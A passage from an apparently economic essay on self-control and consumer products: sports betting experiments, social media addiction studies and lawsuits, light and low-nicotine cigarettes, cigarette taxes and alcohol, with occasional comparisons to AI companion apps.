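People might bet heavily because they greatly enjoy it, misjudge its cost, or lack self-control. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, ran a field experiment to distinguish these explanations. They recruited frequent American bettors through social media advertisements, required them to share their betting records, and surveyed them three times between April and June 2024. The final sample had 444 people, half of whom had been betting more than $153 a week.

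Brown and colleagues measured overoptimism by asking participants how much they expected to win or lose per $100 bet over the next month, then comparing the answers with their records. On average, participants expected to break even but lost $7.50 per $100. About 10% were too optimistic by more than $20 per $100, while 9% were too pessimistic.

People who mostly bet on parlays made the largest mistakes. A parlay pays out only if several things all happen, such as one team winning and a particular player scoring. These bettors were overoptimistic by 18 cents more per dollar than people who rarely bet on parlays. Parlays are also unusually profitable for sportsbooks. In the few states that report them separately, they bring in 60–75% of sportsbooks' revenue from only 25–35% of the money bet, according to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling*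 (2026).

Measuring self-control took an extra step. Brown and colleagues offered a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid participants 2 cents for each dollar by which they reduced their betting over thirty days, up to a limit. They then asked how large a fixed payment people would accept instead. Someone with no self-control problem would value the bonus at the money they expected to receive, minus the enjoyment they would give up to earn it. For the average participant, that came to $15.72. Participants in fact valued the bonus at $17.58. They were giving up $1.86 for help in betting less, and they expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274, so the self-control problem was worth

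$1.86 / $274 ≈ 0.7 cents per dollar bet.

This figure would be too low if people failed to foresee their own lapses, but Brown and colleagues found no sign of that. Participants slightly overestimated how much they would bet in the coming month.

The two biases together determine the size of a corrective tax. If someone bets as though each dollar costs 10 cents less than it does, a tax of 10 cents per dollar leads them to bet what they would choose without the mistake. Because everyone faces the same tax, the best rate is an average of people's biases that gives more weight to those whose betting would change most in dollar terms. The simple average is about 8.5 cents per dollar, but the weighted average is 4.97 cents because the heaviest bettors count for more and tend to be less overoptimistic. American taxes averaged about 2 cents in 2023. Brown and colleagues estimate that a 4.97-cent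 tax would reduce betting by roughly 30% but deliver only half the benefit of a tax tailored to each person's bias, because it would also discourage people who make no mistake.

These estimates probably understate the problem among ordinary bettors. Of the participants, 96% were male and 82% had degrees. Their average score on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems was less than half that of weekly sports bettors in a nationally representative survey. The study was also too small to examine severe addiction.

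Repeat customers may not learn from experience. Brown and colleagues showed half the participants their past winnings or losses, as some sportsbooks now do. This did not reduce overoptimism, because people already remembered their results fairly accurately but expected to do better. Companion users could make a similar mistake if they remember that last month's conversations did not help them sleep or make friends, but expect next month's to help.

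### What happened to household finances

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states. States then legalised it at different times, so economists could compare households where it was already legal with similar households elsewhere. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues did this with bank and card transactions. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* (2026) reports that the data covered more than 180,000 households and that betting did not replace shopping, lottery tickets or casino trips. Households saved less instead, and their net investment fell by about 14%.

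The damage was worst for people who were already short of money. Credit card balances and overdrafts rose in households with low savings, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*. Bettors with low savings, high debts or previous overdrafts spend twice the share of their income on sports betting that better-off bettors do, according to a policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026).

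*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, by Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, uses credit reports for about 7 million Americans and separates in-person betting from online betting. Legal sports betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points. Adding online betting in states that already allowed it in person lowered them by about 12 points, and bankruptcies and missed payments rose too. These averages cover everyone with a credit report, including people who never bet, so the effect on bettors must be much larger. The bets were much the same online as in person. The main change was that people could place them at any hour on a phone, which is also how people reach a chatbot.

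Not all the evidence points this way. An earlier study by Philander and MacKay, which Forrest and McHale discuss, found online gambling safer than gambling in person after accounting for differences between the people who choose each. The Day's *Study finds residents are fine with state's gambling landscape* reports that a state-funded study in Connecticut found no increase in the number of people with gambling problems after the state legalised online casinos and sports betting in 2021. Debt could still have risen, since someone can run down their savings without meeting the criteria for a gambling problem.

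Lower savings alone do not prove that people made a mistake. A household might knowingly prefer a season of betting to a larger pension, just as it might prefer a holiday. But the people in Brown's experiment thought betting cost them nothing on average, and it is hard to knowingly give up savings for betting while believing that.

### Limits that people choose and limits that rules impose

Customers who want safer gambling can use the tools that operators already offer. In the early Patterns of Play results, about 22% of British accounts had used a deposit limit, which caps how much money a customer can pay in, and 2.3% had used self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the operator to refuse their bets for a set period (SBC News, *GambleAware study recognises deep contrasts of UK online gambling*, 2021). Take-up seems lower in the United States, where 93% of the bettors in Brown's experiment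 had heard of limits but only 7% had used one.

Low take-up might only mean that the settings are hard to find. To test this, Brown and colleagues required half of their participants to enter a weekly limit in every betting app they used and gave them video instructions. Anyone who didn't want a limit could enter $9,999,999. The average participant chose limits that would cut their betting by 3%, although the study's estimate of their self-control problem implied that they would want a 7.7% cut. People who did not want to bet less almost never set a limit that would affect them, so the tool restrained almost only the people it was meant for, but by too little. Many participants were unsure how much they would want to bet in future and seem to have avoided limits for that reason, so being aware of a self-control problem was not enough to make people restrict their own betting.

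A limit at one operator also doesn't stop someone from betting with another. Government limits can have the same problem. Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, while Germany's limit of €1,000 a month for online sports betting covers all licensed operators together.

There is little sign that gambling operators win business by helping customers gamble less. By 2022 more than two thirds of the American jurisdictions with legal sports betting required operators to let customers limit their own betting, so the presence of these tools is weak evidence that operators compete to offer them. Some of the fastest growth has been in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, many of them sports results. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) notes that these markets have fewer consumer protections than sportsbooks.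 Trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, reached $61 billion in the first four months of 2026, compared with $51 billion in all of 2025. People may be choosing them because they can operate in states that ban sportsbooks, but the weaker protections have evidently not put many people off.

Britain has the closest thing to a test of what happens when operators restrain their heaviest gamblers. Between 2017 and March 2023, the regulator imposed £188 million in penalties on operators, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. The largest online operators then began to turn away some of this business. According to regulatory data that Forrest and McHale cite, the number of customers losing more than £500 a month fell by 8%, and one large operator cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years. The operators had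 more active accounts and took more bets, but their revenue fell by about 16%.

So these companies gained customers while becoming more cautious, but earned less, because revenue depends heavily on a small share of accounts. In the British account data, if the bottom half of accounts doubled their spending, revenue would rise by about 0.5%, which is less than companies would lose if one in fifty of the top 1% of accounts left. A company that acted alone would also risk sending its heaviest customers to less scrupulous rivals. A rule that binds every licensed company removes most of that risk, though customers could still move to unlicensed websites.

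Rules can also change the product directly. In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the touch-screen machines in betting shops, from £100 to £2. Players had been able to stake £100 every 20 seconds. Three months later the bookmaker William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops, blaming the fall in its machine revenue. This suggests that the shops had depended heavily on larger stakes. It doesn't show how much less their customers lost overall, since people could move to other machines or bet on their phones. Britain has since limited stakes on online slots too, to £5 a spin from April 2025 and £2 for people under 25 from May.

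### The moderate majority

The industry replies that most people gamble moderately and enjoy it. Brown and colleagues quote the American Gaming Association's head of research, who said of sports betting, "It is not an investment, it's an entertainment option."

The reply is largely right if we count people rather than money. Only 0.7% of British online betting accounts and 1.2% of gaming accounts lost £5,000 in a year, according to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study*. An account just inside the top 20% by amount staked would typically have lost around £100 over the year. Some of these people presumably lost money elsewhere too, but many paid less for gambling than others pay for a streaming service. In Brown's experiment, 81% of participants said betting made watching sport more fun. Brown and colleagues also asked participants how much they would need to be paid to stop betting for thirty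 days. The answers implied that betting was worth more to the average participant than their overoptimism cost them, so a complete ban would probably leave them worse off.

Bettors' stated motives fit the comparison with entertainment less well. In the Sacred Heart University poll, 68.4% gave winning money as a motive and 62.7% gave entertainment. People who buy a cinema ticket know its price, but the average participant in Brown's experiment expected to break even on betting.

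Heavy gambling isn't always harmful, either. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7–12% of people who exceeded its suggested safe limits experienced harm. Some of the top 1% of accounts surely belong to wealthy people who would endorse every bet. But Connecticut's figures suggest that half of sports betting revenue there came from people with gambling problems who made up less than 2% of residents. Even if moderate gamblers are all content with the product, they may have little influence on how operators design it, because the lightest-spending half of customers provides only half a percent of revenue.

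## What does social media show?

Gambling operators get most of their revenue from a few customers, whereas social media companies earn money from nearly all their users by selling advertisers the time those users spend on the platform. Because the service is free, unhappy users can only use it less or leave. This makes social media a closer match than gambling for a free chatbot. It is also easier to study, since phones can record minutes of use exactly.

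### Paying people to use less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studies how much more people use social media than they would have chosen in advance. It defines a product as addictive if using it now makes people want it more later and they also use it more than they planned.

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and his co-authors recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and had them install an Android app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The 1,933 people in the final sample spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers counted as social media. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Almost everyone else said they used them too much, and on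 average wanted to cut down by 34%.

A random quarter of the participants learned that, starting three weeks later, they would be paid to use social media less. They would get $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over a three-week period, up to $150, or $2.50 for each hour not spent. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so a good deal of their time on these apps was worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. People who use social media less for a while evidently come to want it less, since the paid group still used it 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

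The three-week wait before the payments began also tested rational addiction, the theory that people plan their habits. A rational addict expecting a payment would cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. According to Allcott and colleagues, participants who planned this way would have used social media about 16 minutes a day less during the wait. In the second half of the wait, when the effect should have been strongest, the actual participants used it only 2 minutes a day less. They correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood the habit but didn't act on that knowledge.

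### Letting people set limits

In the second part of the experiment, a random 60% of participants received a commitment device, which let them set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When an app reached its limit, it closed. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. Participants earned nothing for setting a limit, but 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one more than three weeks after the last survey. The group's social media use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. By comparison, the sports bettors in Brown's experiment chose limits that would cut their betting by 3%.

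On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% more than $10. Regret, limits set in advance and willingness to pay are each unreliable measures of endorsement, but here they were consistent. People who wanted to cut down also tended to set tighter limits and value them more.

The benefits were modest. Participants in both parts of the experiment reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations among those who were paid, mainly because they could concentrate better. The study found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both treatments improved survey answers two to three times as much among people who had shown more interest in cutting down, or more signs of addiction, at the start. About half of the time the limits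 cut from social media moved to other apps on the same phone, but the study detected no such shift from the payments.

### Where the 31% comes from

The best-known result of the study is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is about twice the 16% reduction that the limits produced, and the difference comes from a model of habit. In its simpler version, a person's daily hours of use in a three-week period are

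x = (ξ + γ − p) / η + λs

Here ξ is how appealing social media is to them without any habit, and p is the price of an hour, which is normally zero. Temptation, γ, is the extra value in dollars that an hour seems to have in the moment but not when planning. Price sensitivity is η (written here as a positive number), and s is the stock of habit, each unit of which raises use by λ. After each period, the new stock is ρ(s + x), so a fraction ρ of both the old habit and the latest use carries over.

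The payments reveal η. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so η is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68. The limits reveal γ, if we assume that they removed all temptation. They reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so

γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour.

Before habits have had time to adjust, a tax of that size would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

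The rate at which the effect of the payments faded gives a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15. If someone uses social media for an extra minute a day indefinitely, their stock of habit settles at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, above where it was. This adds 1.15 × 0.43, or 0.49 minutes, to their daily use. Those 0.49 minutes then strengthen the habit further, and so on. In the long run, removing temptation would therefore reduce use by

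24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of the original 153.

So the experiment measured about half of this effect, and the rest comes from the model. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over time, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. If the model were right about habit, it should have grown as people's habits weakened. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% is therefore the safer estimate of what a good tool achieves over three months.

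Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People often extended their limits, so the limits cannot have removed all temptation, and most alternative versions of the model produce larger effects. Adjusting the sample to look more like the American population also raises the estimate. On the other hand, participants had guidance during the surveys in setting limits that matched the use they said was ideal, and a tool left in a settings menu would surely have less effect.

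Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) revisits their study and adds that social media has changed since 2020. Short videos now take up much more of people's time and may be among the most engaging features of these apps. The experiment also included only adults, with an average age of 34, so it provides no evidence about children.

Individuals differ widely from the average. Self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The use that makes up the 31% may still have value. The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Other estimates put Americans' net gain from a single platform at $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can therefore be much better off having a product even if they use it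 more than they would like.

These numbers may explain why rivals don't rush to offer a less tempting version. Removing the excess use would be worth about $1.50 a week to the average user, which is little reason to switch platforms, but the company that removed it would lose nearly a third of the user time it sells to advertisers. The calculation leaves out any benefits that build up over years. Heavy users would gain far more than $1.50, but the company would also lose the most time from them.

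Ignorance explains little of the problem. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, and the model implies that they were aware of about three quarters of the temptation they faced. Yet only 5% of people who took the first survey said they already used an app to limit their phone use. The researchers aren't sure why. The tools may be too easy to get around, people may not know about them, or the wasted time may not matter enough to people.

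The brief's most useful idea for designers and regulators is a way to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend, but a feature is addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it, and engaging if they would choose to have it and allow themselves more time for it. A company could test this by letting people choose next month's features today, though according to the brief, researchers have done little work of this kind.

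### Platforms that users wish did not exist

Some people keep using social media because everyone they know is there, a reason unrelated to self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered American college students money to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave while other students stayed, and how each would value having everyone's account deactivated, including their own.

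In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average user would need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. If we set the value of four weeks with no one on the platform at zero, these answers imply the values in the last two rows below.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
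|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Implied value of using it while others do | −$28 | −$10 |
| Implied value of not using it while others do | −$87 | −$57 |

Researchers usually measure the value of a free product by asking how much they would have to pay people to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $59 a month to its average user. But the platform makes the students studied worse off, and leaving it alone would make them even worse off because they would miss what others are sharing. The whole $59 is the difference between those two harms. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

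In such a trap, retention is weak evidence that people endorse the product. A student who loves TikTok and one who would pay to abolish it both open the app every day, and both count towards its retention. A rival with a healthier design can't easily attract the second student, who stays on TikTok because the other students are there, so they would have to leave together. American parents have tried to coordinate in a similar way on smartphones through a pledge called Wait Until 8th, in which families promise not to give their children one before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed. According to Allcott and colleagues, more than 145,000 families have joined since 2017.

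The trap can also make self-control problems worse. If one person's overuse makes a platform livelier, the platform draws in their friends, whose habits then strengthen too. The model behind the 31% figure doesn't include this effect.

The students' answers are limited evidence. College students may depend on these two platforms for their social lives more than most adults do, and four weeks is a short time to find other ways of keeping in touch. Some may also have offered to pay to be without social media just to express a general dislike of it, although a real chance of losing the money should have discouraged this.

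The same mechanism should be much weaker for chatbots, because it requires that people who don't use a product are harmed by other people's use of it. People don't miss social events because their friends talk to Replika, and someone who deletes a companion loses only its company. Staying with a companion is therefore better evidence of what a user wants than staying on Instagram, though the desire may still come from habit, present bias or attachment. Even on social media the trap may be weakening, since AI-generated content could make a platform less dependent on other people, as the 2026 brief points out.

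Still, AI products could create traps. A companion app could add group chats or a public feed of characters, which would give it the network effects of a social platform. And if many people spent their evenings with AI companions, those who preferred human company would find less of it, though I know of no experiment that has measured this.

A trap seems more likely with assistants. A student may use one for coursework mainly because classmates do and the teacher marks them against each other, but might prefer that nobody in the class used one.

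### Ranking posts by what people say they want

A platform that cannot learn much from which users stay could ask people what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm, which relied on predicted engagement, chose for about 800 users. They asked those users about these tweets and the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

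Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted, but they did not prefer the political tweets it picked. The algorithm showed people more political tweets that expressed anger or attacked the other side, and these left readers feeling worse about their opponents. When Milli and her co-authors re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the anger and hostility fell, but people might also have seen less from the other side, so ranking by what people say they want can have drawbacks too. The audit asked for opinions while people were looking at the tweets, so the answers are closer to ratings given during use than to judgements made later.

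In a second experiment, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues studied ideals more directly. For *Tailoring Recommendation Algorithms to Ideal Preferences Makes Users Better Off* (2023), they built two recommendation systems, one based on what people actually preferred and the other on what they ideally wanted to prefer, and tested both on 6,488 people. Those who received recommendations based on their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and thought their time was better spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, trusted the company more and said they were more likely to use it again.

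This result is encouraging because a company that could charge for such a service might earn more from it despite the lost clicks. But the participants only said what they would do, and they said it after a brief trial. People often mispredict their own behavior, as gym members do when they sign up for a monthly contract and then go less than they expected. The experiment also didn't test which system participants would choose late at night with both on their phones.

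### When platforms gave up some use

Platforms have run longer tests on real users, and some of the results favour restraint. Meta's analysts described one in *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), in which Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it judged most worthwhile. These users opened the app less at first. Over the following months the loss disappeared, and eventually they used Facebook more, and were more satisfied with it, than people who still received every notification. A likely reason is that people who receive fewer pointless alerts stop ignoring the rest.

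A company that judged the change after two weeks would have dropped it. Short tests can make a company treat its users worse than its own interests require, and longer tests alone would correct that. Training models on users' immediate reactions creates the same problem. But Meta's test ended with more use, so it doesn't show whether the company would have kept a change that satisfied people and permanently reduced their time on the app. If the 31% estimate is even roughly right, giving people what they would choose in advance would often do both.

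Facebook said in 2018 that it would accept a lasting loss of time spent on its site. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. He soon reported that showing fewer viral videos had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company's revenue still rose by 37% that year. So a large platform could give up some of its users' time without losing revenue, at least while advertisers were willing to pay more.

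Facebook's motive is less clear. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that people had been posting and commenting less, and staff feared they might eventually leave. The new ranking gave a substantial comment thirty times the weight of a like. Posts that started arguments did well, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the ranking was rewarding outrage. The company had accepted that people would spend less time on the site, but it had turned to another measure of engagement that it expected to help keep them as users.

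YouTube has gone further in asking people what they value. In 2012 it began recommending videos based on how long people watched rather than how often they clicked. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive. YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they gave four or five. Since few people answer surveys, it trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

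Like other ratings given during use, these survey ratings can miss present bias, because a viewer who is up too late may still give the fourth good video five stars. Outsiders also can't see how heavily the platform weighs the survey against watch time when the two disagree.

All three changes could have served both endorsement and retention, as the optimistic view of markets predicts for many design choices. They show that a company planning a year ahead will often treat its users better than one planning a week ahead, but they don't show what happens to users who will still be using the product in a year and wish they weren't.

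### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

People who believed social media had harmed them could also sue. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers. She said she became addicted to their platforms as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

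American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they argued led to longer and less intentional use. Meta and YouTube argued throughout the trial that the claims intruded on this protection. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in June. They filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

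The verdict concerns one person's injuries and does not establish how often these features cause harm. Later cases have had mixed results. The next plaintiff in Los Angeles, a boy from Florida, settled with the other companies but dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. In November, Snap settled with two teenagers after jury selection had begun, and the other three companies had already settled. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) does not give the settlement amounts.

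The largest change to the products came from a separate case. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists the design changes Meta accepted for children, including a hard cap on daily time, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts that encourage children to compare themselves with others.

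Some of these resemble what adults chose for themselves in the 2020 experiment, when 89% set time limits after someone showed them how. Meta had years to win customers by offering children and their parents a firm cap, but agreed to one only when state governments took it to court. The one-time payment equals about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue. A company that gave up anything close to 31% of its users' time could lose more than that every year.

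## What do cigarettes, alcohol and paid restraint show?

If demand pushes companies towards products people endorse, cigarettes should be an easy case, because so many smokers wish they didn't smoke. *Reducing the nicotine content of cigarettes* (Greenhalgh, Winnall and Scollo, 2019) reports that about 90% of smokers in 2002 regretted starting. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites an earlier estimate that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit.

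Wanting to quit was not enough for most of them. Gruber and Mullainathan also cite a survey in which 56% of American high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years. Only 31% had stopped by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

Millions of smokers would, on reflection, have preferred a different product or none. Tobacco companies knew this and spent heavily on cigarettes designed to appeal to these smokers.

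### Light cigarettes

In 1964 the US Surgeon General published his first report on smoking. Quitting was hard, so many worried smokers switched to cigarettes advertised as having less tar. Makers of these "light" cigarettes put tiny holes in the filters. The holes let in air that diluted the smoke during machine testing, so the machines recorded less tar and nicotine.

Unlike the machine, many smokers cover the holes with their fingers, inhale more deeply, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes, according to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*. They adjust until they get the amount of nicotine they want.

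*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, measured cotinine, which the body produces from nicotine, in smokers' urine. The table compares their cotinine with what the figures on their packets implied, taking smokers of the strongest cigarettes as 100%.

| Average nicotine stated on the packet | Intake implied by the packet | Intake measured |
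|---|---|---|
| 1.1 mg | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 mg | 45% | 76% |
| 0.1 mg | 9% | 53% |

These men had chosen their own brands, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One known difference is that the men who smoked the weakest cigarettes were also closer to wanting to quit, which makes the result worse. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* notes that American health surveys from 2007 to 2012 found no difference in cotinine between smokers of high-tar and low-tar brands.

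*The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* reports that smokers of light and regular brands die of lung cancer at the same rate. It also cites some evidence that health-conscious smokers switched to light brands instead of quitting. If so, light cigarettes helped the industry keep some of the customers it was most likely to lose.

Government testing made the deception easier. Australian health authorities published machine readings from 1967, and cigarette packets carried them until 2006. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* explains that the industry favoured the test method, which imitates human smoking poorly. Smokers could compare brands by an official number, so companies competed to lower it. In 1980 the American company Brown & Williamson spent $150 million launching Barclay, a cigarette with a reading of only 1 mg of tar. It broke sales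 records for a new cigarette within months. Researchers later found that its design got around the test and that its smokers took in far more tar than the machine did.

A Philip Morris executive wrote in 1966 that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration", according to a history by GSTHR, a project on safer alternatives to smoking.

Demand for a safer cigarette was strong, and companies spent heavily to meet it. But smokers couldn't check what reached their lungs, so they bought cigarettes that scored low in machine tests. Users of an AI companion could make the same mistake. Its maker might advertise a good score on a safety test of short, scripted conversations, when the harm comes from talking to it every night for a year. Or the maker might end each chat after an hour, and users who wanted more could start another, much as smokers took extra puffs. Independent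 reviewers would help only if they measured what happens to users as well as what the product does in a test.

### Taking out the nicotine

Philip Morris also tried removing nicotine, the substance that keeps people smoking. In July 1989 it began test-marketing a cigarette called Next in Omaha, Hartford and Toledo. According to the Wikipedia article *Next (cigarette)*, the company extracted the nicotine with high-pressure carbon dioxide, much as coffee companies extract caffeine, and claimed that smokers couldn't taste the difference. An anti-smoking campaigner told Multinational Monitor (1989) that Next was the company's answer to a Surgeon General's report on nicotine addiction.

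Next won less than 0.2% of the market. *Is low-nicotine Marlboro snus really snus?* calls this predictable, because a tobacco product with almost no nicotine is of little use to most smokers.

Next wasn't a fair test of whether smokers would buy a better product, though. It lacked most of the nicotine that makes smoking satisfying but still contained the tar that makes it deadly, and more of it than many other brands. Smokers who wanted to protect their health had little reason to buy it. Later low-nicotine brands such as Quest also failed, and smokers rated them as less satisfying and less pleasant to smoke.

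But smokers tend to benefit when researchers give them very low nicotine cigarettes. Greenhalgh and her co-authors review trials in which people who switched smoked less, became less dependent and often made more attempts to quit. They didn't compensate much by drawing harder, because there was hardly any nicotine to get. Afterwards they generally said they felt less dependent and supported limits on nicotine.

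People who volunteer for a trial may be unusually keen to cut down, but the contrast is still what we would expect if smokers are present-biased. In a shop, smokers have to choose low-nicotine cigarettes over ordinary ones every time they run out, which is when the craving is strongest. A legal limit on nicotine in all brands would remove that choice. In early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed such a limit and predicted that about 20 million more people would quit within five years as a result. By November 2025 no country had put one into effect, and New Zealand had passed one and then repealed it. In American surveys, current smokers support the idea less than people who have quit or never smoked, so many smokers who regret their habit may still not want it restricted.

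Companies have had more success when they kept the nicotine and removed other things, although the first attempts went badly. Time reported that R.J. Reynolds spent an estimated $300 million or more on Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it, and scrapped it after five months of test marketing because most people hated the taste and smell. Nicotine pouches, which people hold in the mouth, lack many of the carcinogens in traditional tobacco products. Philip Morris International sold 581 million cans of its Zyn pouches in the United States in 2024, according to the health website MedShadow, and only three cigarette brands now outsell Zyn there.

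Some of Zyn's customers never smoked, so not all of those sales improve health. But Zyn shows that a company can profit from making a product less harmful without making it less addictive. Makers of AI companions may similarly compete to remove dangerous advice long before they compete to make companions easier to leave.

### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Governments have restrained smokers by taxing cigarettes, a restraint few smokers would choose when buying a pack. Economists disagree about whether this helps the smokers themselves. If smokers are rational addicts, who have already weighed the pleasure against the harm, a tax only makes something they enjoy cost more. If they are present-biased and know it, a tax can leave them better off by making them smoke less in the future, which they wanted but couldn't manage alone. Smoking falls in both cases, so a drop in sales doesn't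 show whether the tax helped smokers.

Gruber and Mullainathan looked at happiness instead. They used surveys that had asked Americans between 1973 and 1998, and Canadians between 1985 and 1998, how happy they were. States and provinces raised cigarette taxes at different times, which allowed comparisons between places. Comparing smokers with non-smokers would have been misleading, because a tax changes who smokes. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore estimated each person's probability of smoking from characteristics such as age, sex, education and income. They then fitted an equation which, leaving out the controls, is

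chance of being unhappy = a + b × tax + c × P + g × (tax × P)

where P is the person's probability of smoking. The number that matters is g. It measures how much more a tax affects someone certain to smoke than someone certain not to. Anything that changes everyone's mood in a state, such as a recession, affects both groups and largely drops out.

In both countries, g was negative. Each extra cent of tax reduced a likely smoker's chance of being unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. Gruber and Mullainathan checked whether likely smokers were happier because of how governments spent the revenue. If so, taxes on petrol and beer should also have made them happier, but there was no clear sign that they did.

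The estimated effects are too large to take literally. A tax of 50 cents a pack would raise a likely American smoker's happiness about as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size. But any gain in happiness from a tax is hard to reconcile with rational addiction. It also suggests that many smokers are at least partly aware of their problem, because in this model a fully naive smoker would notice only the higher price and feel worse off.

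Health warnings, higher taxes and bans on smoking in public places spread over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each reduced smoking. The effect of price is the easiest to measure. Gruber and Mullainathan use estimates that a 10-cent increase, on an average American price of 97 cents in 1999 dollars, reduced smoking by about 6%. Information clearly changed what people bought, but for years many of the smokers it worried switched to light cigarettes.

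A tax also applies in every legal shop and works for people who would never sign a contract to restrain themselves, and a company can't easily sell a product that does the same.

### Alcohol and food

Heavy drinkers, like heavy gamblers, buy far more than their share, so sellers have little to gain from helping them cut down. Schilbach (2019) describes an extreme case in *Alcohol and Self-Control*. He surveyed 1,227 men in ten low-paid occupations in Chennai, India. Three quarters had drunk alcohol the day before, and a quarter were drunk or nearly so during the daytime survey. Depending on the occupation, the men spent between 9% and 43% of their daily income on alcohol. Many of the cycle-rickshaw drivers, whom he studied more closely, told him they badly wanted to drink less, but the market supplied them with cheap, strong spirits. They drank almost nothing except rum and brandy, which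 gave them the most alcohol for their money.

Richer drinkers have more options. The market for alcohol-free beer is growing, and it has done much better than nicotine-free cigarettes, presumably because people also drink beer for its taste and to join in with friends. But we can't tell from higher sales who is buying it. An alcohol-free beer might replace a heavy drinker's fifth pint or a moderate drinker's lemonade, and only the first would show that demand was helping people with a self-control problem.

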